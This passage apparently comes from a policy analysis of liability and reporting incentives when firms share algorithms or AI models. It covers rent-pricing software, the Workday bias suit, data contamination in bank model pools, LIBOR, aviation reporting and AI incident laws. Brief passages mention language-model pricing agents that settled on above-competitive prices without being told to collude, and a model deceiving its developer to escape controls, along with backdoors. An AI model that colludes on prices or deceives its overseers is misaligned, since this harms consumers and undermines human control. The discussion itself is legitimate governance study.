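California and New York have passed laws aimed at this kind of software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. The definition covers algorithms that use public data about competitors, although the RealPage settlement allows the use of such data. The law also makes it harder to get a lawsuit dismissed early.

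New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects rental data from two or more landlords, analyses the data or trains an algorithm on them, and then recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows these recommendations when setting rents can break the law, so both landlords and vendors have reason to ask where the data came from.

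### Does a general language model count?

Landlords could also ask the same chatbot what rent to charge. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) points out that, unlike RealPage, a language model in its standard configuration does not pass one user's information to a competitor in real time, because its parameters are fixed. If one landlord tells the chatbot about empty flats, the answers a rival landlord gets don't change.

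This is a good argument against treating every widely used model as a way for rivals to exchange secrets. The argument is weaker if the provider later trains the model on its customers' conversations, or connects it to a database that several landlords fill. A fixed model can also give rivals similar advice without passing any information between them. In simulated markets, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement, which would be hard to find in such a case.

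A provider can be liable under EU law if it knowingly helps rivals coordinate. According to DLA Piper, evidence could include advertising a tool as a way to raise prices across a market, licensing it to competitors for secret coordination, or ignoring complaints. A provider's contract with customers generally cannot remove that liability.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when many employers use its software. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says Workday's screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

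American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, but they can also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the claim that it was the employers' agent proceed. Workday could be directly liable if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says employers make the hiring decisions.

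The case is ongoing, and in June 2026 the judge refused another request to dismiss claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The disputed claims included disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to imply that the laws of all 50 states would apply instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). The ruling lets Mobley try to prove the claims, but it does not establish that Workday was the employers' agent or that its tools discriminated.

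Whether an applicant can sue the vendor matters because one employer's records may be too few to reveal a bias. Suppose a tool passes 20% of younger applicants and 15% of equally qualified older ones. At an employer with 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. Across 100 such employers combined, chance would almost never produce it. The vendor may be able to see the combined results, while each employer sees only its own.

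### Who could have prevented it?

Any one of the five lenders could have prevented most of the lockouts by using a different model. If that model also wrongly refused 10% of sound applicants, but its errors were independent of the shared model's, the share shut out by all five lenders would fall from 10% to 1%. Even if it wrongly refused 15%, only 1.5% would be shut out, but the lender using it would look worse than its rivals in an ordinary audit. A supervisor could change this by measuring how many people are refused by all five lenders, or by requiring an independent second review for people the shared model turns down.

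In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring market, neither firm can solve the problem alone. If one firm went back to its own staff, the average value of its hires would fall from 61.8 to 61.5, while its rival would gain. Both would have to switch, but an agreement between rivals on which software to use may create an antitrust problem. The Greystar judgment forbids such agreements for rent-pricing software. The vendor could help by giving each firm a separate ranking, provided the rankings' errors were independent.

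RealPage could have built its rent-setting software without rivals' private data, and each landlord could have refused to supply or use that data. It therefore makes sense for the settlements to bind both RealPage and the landlords. Courts have considered industry-wide liability when victims could not identify which manufacturer harmed them, but it is less useful here because renters know who their landlord is and which software it used.

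If Workday's tools did discriminate, each employer could have tested its own results, but only Workday could have compared results across its customers. If the courts decide that Workday was not the employers' agent, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time, and many employers will have too few applications to show a pattern.

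## Why do members under-report contamination, and what would change that?

A member that discovers its own bad records can often save money by saying nothing, because other people then bear most of the loss. Better tracing makes staying silent riskier, but whether a member reports also depends on how the law or the pool's contract treats a member that admits the problem.

### Bank E's choice

Suppose Bank E finds its mislabelled transfers before any customer has complained. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the shared model will cause a loss of 100. With probability t, investigators trace that loss to Bank E, which then pays all of it. Otherwise the five banks split it equally, and Bank E pays 20. On average, silence costs Bank E

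$$0.5\,\bigl[100t + 20(1-t)\bigr] = 10 + 40t$$

If Bank E reports the error, it pays 10 to correct the labels and retrain the model. There is still a 0.1 probability that the error causes a loss of 100 before every bank has installed the new version. Bank E would bear all of that loss, because everyone would know it was the source. Its expected cost of reporting is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.

Reporting saves Bank E money only if t is above 0.25. For everyone together, silence costs 50 and reporting costs 20, so the report is worth making whatever t is. In a pool that uses secure aggregation and keeps no logs, t might be 0.1. Bank E then saves 6 by keeping quiet, and everyone else loses 36.

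The threshold is higher if untraced losses fall on customers instead of the banks, as they often would for the importer. Silence then costs Bank E only 50t, so it reports only if t is above 0.4. Silence is also more attractive in larger pools, because each member bears a smaller share of an untraced loss. If ten banks split the loss, the threshold is 0.33. If only two do, Bank E would always report, because its half of the expected loss is 25, which is more than reporting costs.

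Because the banks are rivals, Bank E might also lose customers by reporting. If those customers were worth 10, the threshold in the five-bank pool would rise to 0.5. It would rise only to 0.44 if Bank E would also lose them when it stayed silent and investigators traced the loss to it.

### When it is cheaper not to look

Before a bank can report bad records it has to find them, and liability can discourage it from looking. Suppose Bank E has a one-in-five chance of holding a bad batch. If it never checks, t is 0.1 and its expected cost is 0.2 × 14 = 2.8. If it commissions an audit, the customers' lawyers may obtain the auditor's report, which raises t to 0.4. Staying silent about a bad batch would then cost 26 and reporting it would cost 20, so Bank E would report, and its expected cost would be 0.2 × 20 = 4. Even a free audit would therefore leave Bank E worse off, although it would cut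 the expected cost to everyone from 10 to 4.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls this a perverse effect of strict liability. A firm that must pay for every wrong has good reason to prevent wrongs, but its monitoring and investigations also produce evidence against it. The paper is mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but the argument also applies to honest errors if the firm is liable without fault.

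One response is to keep audits out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states gave environmental audits some protection of this kind. This removes the penalty for auditing, but a bank could still read its confidential audit and say nothing. Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties that fall if a firm monitors itself, investigates and reports. A firm that has done all this still pays, so it has a reason to prevent mistakes as well as find them. They set this remaining liability at the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of 100, that is 1,000 if the chance is 0.1, but 125 if good monitoring has raised it to 0.8.

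Firms can also avoid learning about problems without deciding to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The paper argues that AI developers should document their risks thoroughly, because judges, lawyers and insurers in another study of the nuclear industry confirmed that good governance records can reduce a firm's liability. Records of careful checks probably would reduce a bank's liability, but records showing that it ignored a warning would not.

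### How large a discount?

In 1994 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how much someone who reports their own violation should pay. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the authorities catch one violator in five. A violator who keeps quiet expects to pay 20. If those who come forward pay just under 20, they will report, and the rule will still deter almost as well because the expected penalty barely changes. The authorities also save the cost of investigating those who report.

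Bank E also has to pay for a repair, so it needs a discount sooner as t falls. At t = 0.2, silence costs it 18, and reporting costs less than that once its expected liability falls from 10 to below 8, a discount of just over 20%. Halving the liability is more than enough, since it reduces the cost of reporting to 15. At t = 0.1, the discount has to exceed 60%. If nobody can trace anything, silence costs 10, the same as the repair alone, so even complete immunity would only let Bank E break even by reporting.

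The other four banks, rather than the customers, could pay for the discount. At t = 0.2, silence costs each of them 8 on average, whereas covering half of Bank E's liability would cost them 1.25 each. They could also pay for the repair. The table compares several terms a pool could put in its contract, starting from t = 0.1.

| Terms of the pool | Silence costs Bank E | Reporting costs Bank E | Cheaper choice |
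|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 14 | 20 | Silence |
| The reporter pays half the loss | 14 | 15 | Silence |
| The reporter pays half, and a silent bank pays an extra 40 if traced | 16 | 15 | Reporting |
| The other banks pay for the repair | 14 | 10 | Reporting |
| The banks keep logs that raise t to 0.3 | 22 | 20 | Reporting |

The best time to agree on such terms is before training starts, when no bank knows whose records will turn out to be bad.

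However, discounts also give a bank less reason to label carefully in the first place. At t = 0.2, a bad batch costs Bank E 18 without the half-price rule and 15 with it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that, where deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, discounts for self-reporting can make misconduct more profitable still and increase the harm. The way managers are paid can make this worse. Accidental mislabelling isn't itself profitable, but a bank does profit by spending less on labelling. This is a reason to offer the smallest discount that works and to combine it with a surcharge for silence.

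American criminal law seems to get the balance between reward and punishment wrong. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) describes a system with more carrots than sticks, in which companies receive generous credit for compliance plans that failed. Even record fines seldom move a company's share price, so the prospect of a smaller fine gives companies little reason to report themselves, and they rarely do.

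### Charging every bank for the whole loss

Discounts and surcharges work poorly when tracing almost never succeeds. Charging the whole group avoids this problem because no one has to find out which member was at fault. Unlike a charge on unusual updates, it also works when secure aggregation hides every update.

Splitting the loss among members isn't enough to control free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that controlling it requires payments that do not add up to what the team gains or loses. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985) applied this to farms that pollute the same river. The authorities can measure the pollution in the water but not each farm's runoff, so each farm's payment depends on the total.

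Suppose each of the five banks pays k whenever the model causes a loss, regardless of who was at fault or whether anyone reported. On average, silence then costs Bank E 0.5k, and reporting costs it 10 + 0.1k. If the banks split the loss equally, k = 20, so silence costs 10, reporting costs 12, and Bank E stays silent. If every bank instead pays the full 100, silence costs 50 and reporting costs 20, so Bank E reports even though nobody could have traced the fault.

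The banks would then pay 500 for a loss of 100. Segerson's scheme can reduce this with a credit when pollution is low. For example, each bank could pay 92 in a year with a loss and receive 8 in a year without one. If banks report their errors and losses occur one year in ten, each bank pays 2 a year on average, which is a fifth of the expected loss. An outside fund that collects the charges, pays the credits and compensates the customers would break even. Staying silent would still cost Bank E 30 more than reporting, the same amount that its silence would cost everyone together.

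One objection is that four innocent banks each pay 92 for an error they couldn't see. Segerson acknowledges that polluters may owe money for causes outside their control, such as the weather. But a bank can escape the charge by leaving the pool, whereas a farmer would have to give up farming. Small banks would have the most reason to leave, since they may not survive a bill of 92 even if it comes only once a decade. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when members dislike risk. What Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract would keep all the money within the team, but rival banks are unlikely to sign it because it punishes every member but one after a bad result.

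The scheme can also fail if the banks cooperate. *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* finds that group charges are severely constrained when the regulator doesn't know how far the members act together. If the five banks decide jointly, they treat a loss of 100 as a loss of 500 and would spend up to 200 on a repair that is worth 40. They would also save 500 between them by hiding the loss. The paper suggests a low charge for groups that cooperate and individual monitoring for those that don't, but the pool lacked individual monitoring.

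The effect of a group charge also depends on whether members can coordinate. Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, reviews the research and concludes that group incentives can be effective, but that their success depends on how members interact, especially when a policy involves a threshold. If the shared model would fail unless three banks all cleaned their records, each might wait for the other two. A group charge therefore suits a small pool whose failures are easy to see from outside. It is a poor fit for a fraud model that freezes a few honest accounts at each bank, because those failures are hard for outsiders to see.

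### LIBOR: reporting on oneself in public

Banks have previously had a strong reason to submit false data to a shared calculation. One such calculation produced LIBOR, an interest rate that helped set the price of loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel in London stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the figures and averaged the rest.

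The administrators also published each bank's own figure. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a high figure suggested that other banks considered the bank risky. Managers at Barclays told staff to submit lower figures after the press commented on its high ones. (Traders at several banks had also asked for false figures to profit from their own contracts.) Dropping extreme figures, like other robust averaging, fails when many banks have the same reason to report too low.

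Barclays was the first bank to settle with the authorities, in June 2012. The British regulator cut the bank's fine by 30%, from £85 million to £59.5 million, for settling early. American penalties brought the total to about £290 million. The discount did not prevent Barclays from being the only bank in the headlines, and its chief executive resigned within a week.

Full immunity did more. When the European Commission fined banks in 2013 for running cartels in interest-rate contracts, UBS avoided about €2.5 billion in fines and Barclays about €690 million because they had revealed cartels to the Commission. Every member of a cartel knows that another may confess first, so t rises with the number of people who know. But perhaps only a few of Bank E's staff know about its honest mistake. Immunity for the first to report would work better if several banks had bought the same bad records from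 one vendor.

A British government review in 2012 proposed the simpler change of waiting three months before publishing each bank's figure. By then, people could infer little about a bank's current health from a high figure. A model pool could likewise tell members immediately what is wrong with the data but identify who supplied it only later, or only to an auditor.

### Test scores and borrowed parts

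AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet when test questions leak into their training data. A developer that reports the leak casts doubt on its own score while its rivals' scores stand. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics test problems, to the web text used to train small language models. The models trained on more copies scored better.

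Few developers report contamination. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined 30 developers and found that only nine had published figures or data on overlap. Four of the nine had released their training data, so anyone could check. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly without the data, so for most models t is close to zero. Some of the other 21 developers may never have looked for overlap, so not reporting it does not necessarily mean they were hiding it.

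Newer figures are no more encouraging, though they measure openness in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers also changed the criteria, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

A dispute in South Korea shows what changes when outsiders can check where a model came from. In 2025 the government chose five teams to build national AI models and expected them to develop the models themselves. In January 2026, critics compared the published weights with those of foreign models. The head of a start-up accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from a Chinese one, but apologised after Upstage showed its training records in public. Critics also found that part of Naver Cloud's model closely matched an image-processing component of Qwen, a family of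 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver confirmed that it had used the component and defended this as a sensible engineering choice. The government dropped Naver from the programme that month because its model did not meet the requirement for independence.

Publishing the weights made borrowed components easy to trace, and training records cleared a developer that had been falsely accused. But comparing the weights would not have revealed wrong labels. A rule that disqualifies anyone who admits to a foreign component also gives developers a strong reason not to mention one. A regulator that mainly wants to know what a model contains would do better to punish concealment more heavily than use.

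### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has had a protected reporting system for fifty years. It was created in response to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were cleared to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

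The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will admit mistakes on these terms, although we can't tell from the number how many accidents the reports prevented.

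A body that received reports from many model pools could copy much of this. In a single pool of five banks, removing the name would hardly help, because the other four could guess which bank handles so many small exporters' transfers. The aviation scheme protects pilots from the regulator but not from claims by injured passengers. Bank E may fear its customers' claims more than a fine, so it would need the contractual discount as well. Pilots also have an incentive that banks lack, because the next crew to make the mistake could be their own.

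### What incident laws miss

Most reporting duties for AI begin after harm has occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. Bank E's discovery of bad labels would not qualify before the model had caused harm.

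The Act's rules for high-risk systems go further. Once they apply, a provider that learns its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities, even if no one has been harmed. A user with reason to think the system poses such a risk must tell the provider and stop using it. In the earlier example of five hospitals that share a model for reading scans, Hospital E would probably have to report its wrong labels, because it also uses the model. The banks would not have this duty, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud.

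The EU's rules on digital resilience let banks voluntarily warn their supervisor of significant cyber threats before any damage occurs. Planted data might count as such a threat, but an accidental labelling error would not.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Tampering with a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hidden trait inherited from another model could be reportable if it led to such deception, but a backdoor that nobody had triggered would not be.

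SB 53 also protects employees who work on such risks if they report serious dangers. This can raise t without any logs, because the engineer who found the bad data may report it even if the company won't. But the law covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not protect an engineer at Bank E.

Extending these duties to every error found before harm would flood the authorities with trivial reports. A narrower rule could require a member to tell the coordinator when it finds a fault that it would want to know about if another member had caused it. The coordinator would then report to the authorities only the faults that had reached a model in use. Members would still need to face some chance of being caught, because the rule does not make a bank that ignores it any easier to trace.

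### Can rivals warn one another?

Companies sometimes say that antitrust law prevents them from sharing safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this fear mostly unfounded for American AI developers that exchange incident reports or test one another's models. A court would probably weigh the benefits of such collaboration against any harm to competition and allow it. Companies may still hesitate, because an investigation is expensive and private parties can also sue. In December 2024 the US authorities also withdrew their guidelines explaining how they judged collaboration between competitors.

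European law causes similar hesitation. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover and that private claims can be even larger. But they conclude that carefully designed cooperation should not raise serious concerns.

The legal risk of a warning depends heavily on its content. "Our labels for small firms' transfers were wrong from March to June" contains no prices, customers' names or business plans, so it is very different from the lease details that landlords sent to RealPage. A message that also included the fee Bank E planned to charge exporters would be harder to defend.

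Agreements to stop work are riskier. If several developers promised to pause their separate models whenever one model failed a safety test, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal whatever its purpose. Felstead notes that a pause required by law, or one that each company truly decided on alone, would not have this problem. Members that withdraw a faulty model they built together face less risk than rivals that agree to hold back competing products.

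Felstead surveys several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Under American law, joint research ventures that notify the authorities are liable for only the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. Some pools could probably use this law already. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for information about risks from the most advanced AI models. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a particular plan.

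Some sharing happens without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have voluntarily agreed to share information, though few details are public. An exemption would remove a reason, or an excuse, for silence, but it would not change Bank E's costs of 14 and 20.

### Making rivals pay for a failed firm

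*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes giving AI companies a financial stake in one another's mistakes. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading companies would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on the American system in which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

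Friedman argues that companies now take too little care because they can't lose more than they own and may fall behind their rivals if they slow down for safety. If they shared the largest losses, they would have reason to watch one another and share safety tools, and regulators could leave much of the detail to them.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages from an accident at one American reactor exceed that reactor's own insurance, the operators of all the others must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. Fear of stricter regulation encouraged this, and the shared liability may have too. Power companies also compete less directly than AI developers do, so they lose less by opening their plants to one another.

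The usual objection is moral hazard, the risk that a company will be less careful if others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible company has paid everything it can, so that it bears as much as it does today. Friedman concedes that bankrupting a company might be unwise if it were close to an important safety advance, and suggests alternatives such as making it repay the others over time.

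Free riding is harder to deal with. Suppose one of five companies could cause damage of 1,000 and would pay only 400 of it, leaving the other four to pay 150 each. A check on that company costs 20 and lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. It would save each of the four 15 on average, so none would pay for it alone, although together they would save 60. They would have to agree to share the cost, which is one reason Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption. The formula for each company's share also needs work, because if it measures only computing power and revenue, a company that cleans its data pays as much as one that doesn't.

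Shared liability also gives a company good reason to warn a rival if it spots a fault in the rival's model before a disaster. After a disaster, the same company would have to help pay if a court held the rival liable, so it gains if nobody can prove what went wrong. Friedman accepts that the scheme works only if courts can establish liability. Reducing the share owed by any company that had passed on a warning before the disaster would give it a reason to keep the evidence and produce it.
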